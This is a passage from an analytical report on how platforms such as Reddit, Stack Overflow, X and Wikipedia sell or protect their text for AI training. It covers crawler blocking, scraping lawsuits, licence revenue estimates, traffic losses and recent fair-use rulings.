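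American courts may not treat ignoring robots.txt as circumvention, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans. Circumvention means bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. In Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, a publisher's copyright suit, Judge Sidney Stein declined to apply the ban to violations of robots.txt.

### Blocks at the network

A site can also refuse to send the page. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly run servers that sit between websites and their visitors. When a request arrives, the company checks its IP address, the stated name of the program that sent it, and how that program connects and behaves. The company can then forward the request to the site, reject it, or set a test that an ordinary browser would pass.

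These blocks work well against crawlers that identify themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare published a test of what happens when a crawler doesn't. It created new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred Perplexity's crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity's chatbot what the sites contained. The chatbot answered in detail. Cloudflare said Perplexity had switched to an undeclared crawler disguised as a Chrome browser, which made three to six million requests a day to sites on Cloudflare's network. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells protection from crawlers, so it had an interest in the result, but others could repeat the test.

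Scrapers can also hide by renting internet addresses. X alleges that Bright Data rotates through millions of them and advertises a "99.99% success rate", according to a November 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. X says that when it blocks an address, the scraper comes back with another one. It also says scrapers make up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic but 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, which ought to make them easier to spot.

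Cloudflare's pay per crawl, which it began testing privately in July 2025, lets a site's owner charge crawlers a flat price per request instead of blocking them. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives the price and error code 402, "Payment Required". It can accept the price in a second request, or state the most it will pay in its first. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. Each crawler signs its requests with a cryptographic key so that an impostor can't run up its operator's bill.

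Reddit and Stack Overflow both publicly supported Cloudflare's campaign to make AI crawlers ask permission. But for a platform of Reddit's size, charging per page may bring in less than a contract. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, developers would have to fetch 60 billion pages a year to match the $60 million that Google reportedly pays. The platform would also earn nothing from a scraper that gets past the block.

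### One crawler for search and AI

Platforms can't easily use these blocks against Google. OpenAI and Anthropic run separately named crawlers for training and for search, so a site can refuse one and admit the other. Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for its ordinary search results and for the AI answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its Google-Extended setting lets a site keep its pages out of training for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, without affecting search, but it doesn't cover those AI answers. A site can limit the use of its pages in them by forbidding Google to show excerpts, but its ordinary search results then lose their excerpts too.

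Reddit has been willing to block a less important search engine. After Reddit disallowed all crawlers in mid-2024, its recent posts disappeared from Microsoft's Bing, 404 Media reported that July. Google, which had a contract with Reddit, still showed them. Reddit could manage without Bing's visitors, but about half of its visits came from Google in late 2025, by an estimate Huffman accepted.

If Google's contract lapses and Reddit keeps admitting Googlebot, Google loses the structured feed but can still read the public threads and use them in AI answers. Reddit could prevent this only by blocking Googlebot and losing its visitors from Google search. Google would suffer as well, because many people add "reddit" to their searches to find answers written by people. Both companies would be hurt if they failed to agree, which is a reason to expect them to settle.

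Giving Google access also gives blocked developers another way to get Reddit's text. Google's results pages include excerpts from Reddit threads, which those developers can copy.

### Reddit's login plan

On October 29, 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". In a post on his profile, he gave four reasons: a better user experience, a better advertising business, safety regulation, and protection of Reddit's data. He said the "vast majority" of unauthorised copying happened through pages that people can read without an account, but he gave no figures (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*).

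Much of Reddit may stay open to visitors without an account. They will still be able to see the homepage and any thread they reach from a search result or a shared link, Fischer reports. Reddit hasn't decided what else to leave open. It said it would begin tests outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026 and expand gradually, but it didn't name the countries. Users won't have to give their real names.

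Requiring readers to log in helps Reddit because it can limit how much each account reads and ban accounts that behave like machines. The cost to a scraper depends on the limits. Reddit gains about a billion posts and comments a quarter, or 11 million a day. In an example with invented limits and prices, an account can read 5,000 of them a day, costs $1 to create and lasts a week before Reddit catches it. A scraper would then need 2,200 accounts to keep up, at a cost of about $114,000 a year. If Reddit cut the limit to 500 and caught every account within a day, the scraper would need 22,000 new accounts daily, at about $8 million a year. A scraper would have other costs too, but even the higher figure is far below $60 million. Reddit would probably need the threat of a lawsuit as well as a login wall to support a fee that large.

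Scrapers can also exploit the exception for linked threads. A browser normally reports which page a visitor came from, but a scraper can falsely report that it came from Google. Reddit could limit how many linked threads each internet address may open, which would force the scraper to rent addresses again. AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pose a different problem because they can read a page inside the user's own logged-in session, where the visit looks much like a person's.

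Reddit would lose readers if it closed those gaps. Nearly 59% of its daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026). Reddit's chief operating officer says logged-in users are about five times as engaged, which would put logged-out visitors at only roughly 22% of all engagement. But some of them would eventually have signed up, and Huffman told Fischer that Reddit will track how many visitors do so when it judges the tests.

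Users objected to the plan. Reddit's shares also fell 18% in after-hours trading, though Reuters linked the fall to Huffman's warning that daily visitors could drop by a low double-digit percentage that quarter. On November 1, *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026) still described the change as one Reddit was looking to make.

### What platforms can sue over

Users own the copyright in their posts, so a platform can't simply sue a scraper for infringing it. Platforms have instead sued under state law for breach of contract (violating the site's terms), unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit the scraper ought to pay for) and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case servers). They also sue under the DMCA's ban on circumvention.

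Judges have disagreed about which of these claims federal copyright law displaces. The table shows early rulings on whether claims could go forward, and none of them decides who wins.

| Claim | X v. Bright Data (2024) | Reddit v. Anthropic (March 2026) | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms that forbid copying | Displaced | Not displaced | Not claimed |
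| Unjust enrichment | Displaced | Not displaced | Displaced |
| Burdening servers | Can proceed | Not displaced | Not claimed |
| Bypassing access controls | Can proceed | Not claimed | Can mostly proceed |

### X v. Bright Data

In his first opinion, issued in May 2024, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California emphasised that the case concerned only posts that anyone could read without logging in. X's non-exclusive licence to those posts gave it no right to stop others from copying them.

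Alsup considered why X didn't take ownership of the posts. Doing so would endanger its legal immunity, because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. X wanted to keep that protection while charging for copies of the posts as if it owned them. Its terms also covered usernames, likes and short comments, which copyright law leaves free for anyone to use. Alsup concluded that X was trying to create a "private copyright system".

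X did better with claims about access. In November 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let X revise its complaint. X now alleged that most of its content had required a login since July 2023, and that Bright Data could scrape at the scale it promised only by opening huge numbers of fake accounts. Judge Alsup found this plausible. He also provisionally accepted X's argument that it had lost money because Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's API. If that theory succeeds at trial, a platform could recover unpaid licence fees from a scraper even if it doesn't own the posts. X's new DMCA claims also went forward, mainly because Bright Data did not contest them at that stage.

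Logging in can also affect whether a platform's terms bind a scraper. In January 2024 another federal judge held that Meta's terms didn't prohibit scraping public pages of Facebook and Instagram while logged out, according to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data. A scraper that opens an account has to click to accept the terms, which makes it harder to argue that they don't apply. A login wall could therefore improve Reddit's position in court even if scrapers could easily get around it.

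Enforcing terms aggressively is also risky. Bright Data countersued, alleging that X's terms create an illegal monopoly over public data and that X changed its practices to help Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Alsup let most of the countersuit proceed in April 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). In another case, appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's case against two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, and one questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

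### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that the suit was really about unauthorised use of Reddit's text, which is a matter for copyright law.

Judge Thompson rejected the argument in March 2026, using a different test from Alsup's. Alsup had asked whether enforcing the platform's terms would undermine copyright law's purposes. Thompson asked whether each of the five claims contained an extra element that made it different in kind from a copyright claim, and found that all five did. A contract claim can pass her test and fail his, because enforcing a promise not to copy can undermine copyright law's purposes even if the promise is different in kind from a copyright.

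The claim that Anthropic interfered with Reddit's contracts with its users is about privacy. Crowell & Moring explain that Thompson saw users' privacy rights under the user agreement as separate from any right to control copying. This is probably Reddit's best answer to Alsup, who had suggested that copyright law should leave room for claims that protect users' privacy. But he also thought X's privacy arguments didn't match its demand for payment.

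Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that Thompson's order settles only which court hears the case. Thompson describes Anthropic as "contractually bound" by the user agreement, but Rijo notes that such statements rest on Reddit's own allegations. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots but not scraping.

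The case is now in San Francisco Superior Court, where Anthropic can contest the facts and will presumably argue again that copyright law displaces Reddit's claims. The outcome matters for data licensing because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If Reddit wins on contract, developers could owe it money for scraping its site even if training on the text is lawful.

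### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other lawsuit concerns posts taken from Google's search results. SerpApi sells a tool that copies those results, and Reddit says Perplexity used it to collect excerpts from Reddit posts and base its answers on them. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. Reddit had also created a test post as a trap, which only Google's search engine could crawl, and said the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

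The barrier in this case is SearchGuard, Google's anti-bot system, which uses tests to tell people from programs before showing search results. Reddit argues that getting around it is illegal circumvention.

Perplexity and SerpApi both asked the court to dismiss Reddit's case. Perplexity said that Reddit had used a "daisy chain" to link Perplexity to any wrongdoing, and that just buying scraped data doesn't break the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi (2026) said in a press release that people had posted on Reddit "publicly, freely, and in good faith", and that Reddit now wanted to make money from what they wrote.

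Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let most of the DMCA claims go ahead on July 31, 2026. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that he found Reddit's injuries to be within the range the law was meant to cover. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't be controlling access if any person can read the results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for a home's residents. He also held that Reddit can sue without owning the posts, because the DMCA lets anyone injured by the circumvention bring a claim.

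Engelmayer accepted, as Alsup had, that lost fees can count as an injury. With SerpApi's tool available, Perplexity had no incentive to buy a licence as other AI companies had done. He rejected Perplexity's attempt to blame its supplier, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set up and run the searches itself. But he dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, which he saw as copyright claims in substance. Four months earlier, Thompson had let Reddit's versions of both claims go ahead.

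A judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed Google's claims in a similar case against SerpApi. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that she did not let Google bring its claims over results without copyrighted content again. She gave Google 21 days to revise a narrower claim about copyrighted images, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*.

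Loeb & Loeb attribute the different results partly to what each company said about its licences. Google had stated only that it had some. Reddit described contract terms that limited how Google could use the posts and required it to protect them from unauthorised access. Engelmayer took those terms as evidence that Reddit had authorised Google to put up the barrier. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that a platform with well-documented licences is better placed to sue people who evade its partners' defences.

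So selling data can help a platform keep out developers who do not pay. This gives Reddit another reason to renew its contract with Google. If the contract lapsed while Google kept showing Reddit's posts, Google might no longer have a duty to protect them, and Reddit could find it harder to bring a case like this one over later scraping.

### Copies already made

A login wall doesn't affect copies made before it went up. Courts can sometimes order a scraper to delete what it took. LinkedIn obtained an agreed order that permanently bars two software companies from its site and requires them to destroy any data they collected, according to Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*. But that order binds only the two companies that agreed to it. To have the Pushshift files deleted this way, Reddit would have to find and sue everyone who has downloaded them, many of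 whom are anonymous and outside the United States.

Because data can be copied, a barrier also has to stop nearly everyone. If Reddit keeps out 99 scrapers and the hundredth publishes its copy, the other 99 can download it. Google or OpenAI might still refuse to use a file that came from fake accounts, because they are rich enough to be worth suing. A small developer in another country has less reason to fear a lawsuit, but it was never likely to pay $60 million a year.

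## What the deals earn and what they cost the platforms

Outsiders can use Reddit's accounts to estimate what it earns by selling text. Its February 2024 prospectus disclosed data licences signed that January, worth $203 million in total over terms of two to three years. The prospectus gives a minimum of $66.4 million in revenue from them for 2024, about 6% of Reddit's projected revenue for that year according to The Information.

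Google probably accounts for most of the $203 million. It reportedly pays $60 million a year, and an analyst on Reddit's July 2026 earnings call expected renewals early in 2027, which suggests a three-year contract. Three years at that price would total $180 million, leaving $23 million for all the other licences in the first batch.

OpenAI signed with Reddit in May 2024, too late to appear in the prospectus, and neither company published a price. OpenAI got access to Reddit's live feed, and in return it also became an advertising partner and agreed to help Reddit build AI features. Some of what Reddit receives for its text may therefore show up in its accounts as advertising revenue or as lower spending on technology.

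### Eleven quarters of "other revenue"

Reddit doesn't report its licence income separately. It includes it in "other revenue", along with sales of virtual goods and subscriptions to Reddit Premium, which removes advertisements. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Other revenue | Total revenue | Other as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 20 | 243 | 8% |
| Q2 2024 | 28 | 281 | 10% |
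| Q3 2024 | 33 | 348 | 10% |
| Q4 2024 | 33 | 428 | 8% |
| Q1 2025 | 34 | 392 | 9% |
| Q2 2025 | 35 | 500 | 7% |
| Q3 2025 | 36 | 585 | 6% |
| Q4 2025 | 36 | 726 | 5% |
| Q1 2026 | about 38 | about 663 | 6% |
| Q2 2026 | 43 | 805 | 5% |
| Q3 2026 | 48 | 895 | 5% |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the total in PPC Land (2026) minus the advertising revenue in Rijo. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is an estimate from Reddit's reported growth rate.

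Revenue on this line barely changed from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, which is consistent with fixed annual fees. It then rose by about a third in three quarters, with no announced change to the Google contract.

A rough calculation suggests that the new money came mainly from buyers other than Google. In 2023, before the large contracts, other revenue was about $15 million, or $4 million a quarter. If subscriptions and virtual goods still bring in $4 million a quarter, licensing earned about $44 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's share would be $15 million, leaving $29 million from OpenAI and everyone else. The same subtraction for a year earlier leaves $17 million. On these assumptions, income from buyers other than Google grew by about 70% in a year.

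That fits Huffman's claim that the market is expanding, but the calculation doesn't distinguish new customers from higher payments by existing ones. Some of the buyers may not be AI developers, since Cision, which tracks what people say about companies, also licenses Reddit's data. And if Premium subscriptions have grown along with the site, part of the increase comes from them rather than from licensing.

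Licensing is a bigger part of Reddit's profit than of its revenue, because selling more advertisements takes salespeople, while sending an existing feed to another customer costs little. If the whole $48 million were profit, it would equal 12% of Reddit's $402 million in adjusted EBITDA for the quarter (profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and stock-based pay). The true share must be lower, because Reddit also has to run the feed, manage the contracts and pay lawyers to pursue scrapers.

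### The renewal with Google

The July 2026 reports that Reddit might stop supplying Google all go back to one Wall Street Journal article, Bruell's *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bruell wrote that Reddit had "discussed" shutting off Google's access to its content for AI use and that executives were weighing what Reddit still gained from the arrangement. Later headlines made this sound closer to a decision than it was.

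The article appeared on July 21. The next day, the Journal corrected some of its figures on how much search traffic news sites had lost, PPC Land reports. The correction doesn't affect what the article said about Reddit.

Nine days later, on Reddit's earnings call, an analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. "I think the range of outcomes is wide," he replied. He also said that the company's licensing strategy hadn't changed. Another analyst asked about search traffic and for a date by which the talks would end. Huffman answered only the part about search traffic.

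According to Columbia Journalism Review, which cites Bloomberg, Reddit executives floated "dynamic" pricing in 2025, under which Reddit's fee would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. That would tie the fee to AI answers, the use that probably displaces the most visits, but it would also make Reddit's income less predictable. By Promptwatch's count, Reddit's citations in Google's AI Mode fell by 31% within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, so a fee that followed citations closely would also have fallen.

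Fischer reports that when Reddit announced its login plan on October 29, it also said it would keep licensing content to others. By early December 2026, neither company had announced a renewal or an end to their deal.

### What other platforms earn

Stack Overflow's licence income is harder to estimate. Its owner, the Dutch investment group Prosus, bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021. Prosus reported about $115 million of revenue from the business in the year to March 2025 but didn't say how much came from AI developers. Chandrasekar described the company's income as three quarters from private knowledge bases and one quarter from advertising, which add up to the whole without any licence income. He may have counted licences with the business products, or the income from them may have been small.

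His split limits what Stack Overflow could lose in advertising to a quarter of $115 million, or about $29 million a year. Even if every reader of the public site disappeared, the company would lose less advertising revenue in a year than Reddit earns from advertising in two weeks. With so little advertising revenue at risk, Stack Overflow can afford to license its old answers for a modest fee.

Automattic, which owns the blogging services Tumblr and WordPress.com, is private and publishes no accounts. The Information lists both services among the platforms that have struck licensing agreements. 404 Media reported in February 2024 that Automattic was preparing to sell posts by users of both services to OpenAI and to Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The price never became public. Tumblr clearly needed the money, since Automattic's chief executive had said in 2023 that Tumblr was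 spending about $30 million a year more than it earned. A platform in that position will accept a lower fee than a profitable one, particularly if it doesn't expect its advertising revenue to recover.

X, formerly Twitter, once earned far more from data than Reddit does now. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, it reported $572 million from "data licensing and other", about 11% of its revenue. That figure included some income from advertising services. Most of the data customers were businesses, such as marketing and financial firms, that wanted to know what people were talking about that day rather than train language models.

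Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025. Three months later, X changed its developer terms to forbid using its posts to train large AI models. X's text now helps to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and no outside AI developer pays a published price for the same use. xAI gives up roughly $175 million a year by withholding the posts, if rivals would have paid about what Reddit seems to earn from licensing. Withholding them could still be worthwhile if they make Grok better in ways competitors can't copy.

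### Wikipedia, which sells what it gives away

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, provides the closest thing to a direct test of whether a platform can sell text that is also available for free. Anyone may download all of Wikipedia's text and reuse it commercially under a Creative Commons licence, so paying gives a developer no additional permission. Common Crawl also copies millions of Wikipedia's pages.

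The foundation has nonetheless run a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, since 2021. Customers receive each edit as it happens, in a machine-readable format, with technical support and a reliability guarantee. They can also get complete copies without assembling them themselves. Google was the first announced customer. In January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers.

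Text can be sold even when free copies exist, including to companies with their own crawlers and thousands of engineers, but the free copies seem to keep the price low. Wikimedia Enterprise earned roughly $3 million a year at first and about $8 million in the year to June 2025. Reddit's licensing income, estimated at $175 million a year, is more than twenty times as high, although Wikipedia is one of the most widely used texts in AI training.

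Several things could explain the gap. Wikimedia exists to spread free knowledge and has no shareholders pressing it to charge more. Some customers may pay partly to support Wikipedia or to look generous, in which case the service alone is worth even less than $8 million. Reddit has more text, and much of it is opinion and personal experience that an encyclopedia excludes. Probably most important, Reddit can threaten to cut off or sue a developer who doesn't pay, while Wikimedia has promised not to stop anyone from using the text.

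Stack Overflow's position is closer to Wikimedia's than to Reddit's because its old answers, like Wikimedia's content, are free to download and reuse. If buyers see Stack Overflow and Wikimedia the same way, Stack Overflow can charge for up-to-date, convenient access but not much for the old answers.

Wikimedia also shows that a site can lose visitors without selling anything exclusive. In October 2025, the foundation reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than a year earlier. It blamed AI and search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's text. Since that text was free to all of them, refusing to sell Enterprise subscriptions wouldn't have kept those readers.

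### What lost visitors could cost Reddit

In October 2026, Reddit warned that its 130 million daily visitors could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" before the end of the year, but only if search visits kept declining, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). The company had not forecast a drop.

The visitors Reddit is most likely to lose are those who arrive from Google without logging in. Reddit had 77.7 million of them a day in the second quarter, compared with 52.6 million who logged in, according to PPC Land. It then stopped publishing the split, even though investors' interest in it was at its highest.

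Reddit earns much less from those 77.7 million logged-out visitors than their number suggests. The app and logged-in users bring in more than 80% of the income Reddit earns from its audience, so everyone else accounted for less than 20% of its $847 million in third-quarter advertising revenue, or at most $169 million. That is at most about $2.20 for each logged-out visitor, compared with at least $12.90 for each logged-in one, if the numbers of each stayed about the same from one quarter to the next.

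These figures are a rough upper limit on the advertising revenue Reddit could lose. The last column shows the share of each loss that the Google licence would have to cause to cancel out Google's fee of $15 million a quarter.

| Loss of visitors | Daily visitors lost | Advertising lost per quarter, at most | Share the licence must cause to cancel the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of all daily visitors, all logged out | 16 million | $34 million | 44% |
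| A third of logged-out visitors | 26 million | $56 million | 27% |
| Every logged-out visitor | 78 million | $169 million | 9% |

The first row uses 12% as an example of a "low-double-digit" fall. At that level, Google's contract would lose Reddit money only if the licence caused nearly half of the lost visits. In the second row, it would lose money if the licence caused a little over a quarter of them. If the licence causes a tenth of the decline, Reddit should renew in either case, even at the old price.

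The actual loss could well be smaller than the table shows. Reddit sells advertising by auction, so having fewer ad spaces can raise the price of the rest. It also earned $11.85 per American user in the second quarter but only $2.26 per user elsewhere, so losing a reader in Brazil costs it much less than losing one in Ohio. Its advertising revenue rose by $85 million between the second and third quarters while search visits were falling.

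The table leaves out people who would have signed up later. Suppose one in ten of the 26 million visitors in the second row would eventually have become a daily logged-in user. At $12.90 each per quarter, those 2.6 million people would have brought in about another $33 million a quarter. One in ten is probably too high, since 2.6 million is about three quarters of Reddit's net growth in logged-in users over the past year. A much lower rate would still add to the loss every quarter for as long as those people would have stayed.

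### How much of the loss the licence explains

Reddit's traffic surged after the contracts began. In October 2025, more than a year and a half after Google signed, Huffman said on Reddit's earnings call that traffic from external search was "basically flat."

Huffman has also attributed part of the volatility outside the United States to a cause unrelated to AI answers. Reddit machine-translates threads so that people can find them in other languages, and in July 2026 he said that visits to these translations had declined. He admitted that Reddit usually gets little insight into why its search traffic changes.

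Other websites have lost visitors as well. The Journal's corrected figures, as PPC Land gives them, show search traffic falling by 28% at USA Today, 35% at Reuters and 43% at Business Insider, but rising by about 16% at the Guardian and 15% at the BBC. The comparison is rough, because these are news sites and OpenAI isn't Google. But the Guardian and Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, have both licensed articles to OpenAI, and their opposite results suggest that licensing isn't the main cause.

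The best evidence on the effects of AI Overviews comes from an experiment that randomly assigned which users saw the AI summaries, so other differences between users should even out. PPC Land reports that the experiment, released in June 2026, found a 39.8% cut in clicks on ordinary search results, with no measurable gain in user satisfaction. An earlier Ahrefs analysis found 58% fewer clicks for top-ranking pages when an AI Overview appeared, but this is only a correlation, and the summaries may appear mostly on searches that would have drawn fewer clicks anyway.

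An effect of 40% is large enough on its own to explain a steep fall in Reddit's search visits. The licence probably adds little, though a structured feed may help Google find better threads and summarise them more completely.

Refusing to supply AI companies may not protect visits either. PPC Land describes two studies of news publishers that blocked AI crawlers. One found that they lost 23.1% of their visits, or 13.9% on a measure that counted only human browsing. The other estimated an average loss of about 7% and attributed it mostly to the publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers. Publishers already in trouble may be quicker to block crawlers, so the larger numbers could exaggerate the effect. But neither study supports the idea that withholding text brings readers back, which the self-damage argument depends on.

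### Fewer people writing

A platform can lose writers as well as readers, and the strongest evidence of this comes from Stack Overflow. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares posting there before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. To allow for other causes, it also compares Stack Overflow with similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to the chatbot, and mathematics forums, where the first version wasn't much help.

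Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The study found that experienced users cut back along with new ones and that the votes posts received didn't change noticeably, so the site seems to have lost good questions to ChatGPT as well as the beginners' questions that experts were tired of answering.

Kenny Ching has since found that high-reputation members withdrew faster than others. For a company selling ranked expert answers, this is worse than an equal fall in participation among all members, because high-reputation members write many of the answers that buyers want.

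Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, estimated that ChatGPT reduced visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%. They found no similar decline in posting on Reddit's programming forums, which cover many of the same subjects, and attributed the difference to social ties among Reddit's users. People can ask a chatbot to fix an error message, but they still need a forum to complain about a new programming language to others who use it.

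Wikipedia's losses also depend on how easily a chatbot can replace the text. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues sorted articles by how closely ChatGPT could reproduce their content. After ChatGPT's release, editing and viewing fell more for the articles it could reproduce closely than for the others.

All three groups of researchers measured what happened after ChatGPT appeared, not what happened after a platform signed a licence. Stack Overflow announced its first large AI partnership in early 2024, more than a year after the decline that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found. Refusing to sell couldn't have prevented that decline, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT before Stack Overflow was selling AI licences. To measure a licence's additional effect, a researcher would need to compare forums whose posts a chatbot could fetch live with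 similar forums whose posts it could not.

If chatbots reduce contributions whether or not the platform sells its data, the fee partly compensates for a loss that would have happened anyway. The platform could spend the money on keeping its writers, by improving the site or paying for answers to hard questions.

### Protests against the sale

Users have objected to these deals, but their protests have so far done the platforms little harm. The largest took place in June 2023, when moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private after the company announced what it would charge for its API. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that he would have to pay about $20 million a year, and he closed the app.

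Most of the protesters were defending apps like Apollo, not objecting to AI training, but the charges they opposed were aimed partly at AI developers. Huffman had justified the charges partly by saying that Reddit shouldn't give its valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that visits to Reddit fell by about 7% on the second day of the protest. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their forums closed, and most forums reopened. Nine months later, Reddit sold shares to the public.

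Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike the same month, mainly over a new rule that made it harder to remove AI-generated answers, but also because the company had stopped publishing its free data dumps. The company resumed the dumps within days, so the protest preserved a free substitute for its paid feed. Users who deleted or defaced their answers after the 2024 OpenAI deal achieved less, because the company restored the posts and suspended accounts.

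After reports of its planned data sale, Automattic added a setting that lets Tumblr and WordPress.com users keep their public posts from being shared with AI companies. 404 Media had reported that the company's first collection of Tumblr data wrongly included some private and deleted posts. Opt-outs make the licensed collection smaller and may also skew it, since professional writers and artists seem especially likely to opt out.

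Reddit has not shared its licence fees with users, but before its stock market listing it invited about 75,000 of them, including moderators, to buy shares at the offer price of $34. The shares closed at $178.07 on July 30, 2026, according to PPC Land. But the gains went to users who had money to invest, whether or not their posts had been useful to an AI developer.

Reddit users can protest most directly by deleting their posts, but this mostly affects paying customers, because old copies of the Pushshift files still contain the deleted posts.

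## How copyright rulings change the price

Part of a licence fee pays for protection from copyright claims, so a court ruling can raise or lower the fee even if the text stays the same. US law is still unsettled. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted text was fair use, and it ruled for the copyright owner. But the system in that case was a legal search engine that did not generate text, and the decision binds trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

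In 2025, two trial judges in California accepted, for different reasons, that training chatbots on books could be fair use. A third judge, in New York, is hearing the largest case, in which the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He had not ruled on fair use at the start of November 2026.

### From a ruling to a fee

The worked example multiplied a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit by the sum at stake. That chance has two parts, because somebody has to sue first. A licence may also remove only some of the risk, so the full calculation is:

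**Legal cost avoided = chance of a suit × chance of losing it × sum at stake × share of the risk the licence removes**

A fair use ruling mainly changes the chance of losing. How much the price then changes depends on the other three terms, which can differ enormously between sellers.

In this example with invented figures, a developer has copied text from a newspaper and a forum. It thinks the newspaper is 50% likely to sue for $500 million, and the forum's users are 2% likely to sue for $50 million. It has a 40% chance of losing either case, and a licence would remove the whole risk. Legal protection is then worth $100 million in the newspaper's licence and $400,000 in the forum's. If a ruling doubles the chance of losing to 80%, the newspaper can ask for another $100 million and the forum for another $400,000.

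A trial judge's opinion should move these estimates less than an appeals court's, because other judges don't have to follow it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

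Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

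The appeals court agreed that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair, because Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with it. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). A use is transformative if it gives the copied work a new purpose or character. Ross could also have written its own questions from ten million court opinions that were free of copyright. It used the headnotes because that was faster, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

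Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT, though he expects other judges to borrow its method. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, that the reasoning should concern generative AI companies facing copyright suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases.

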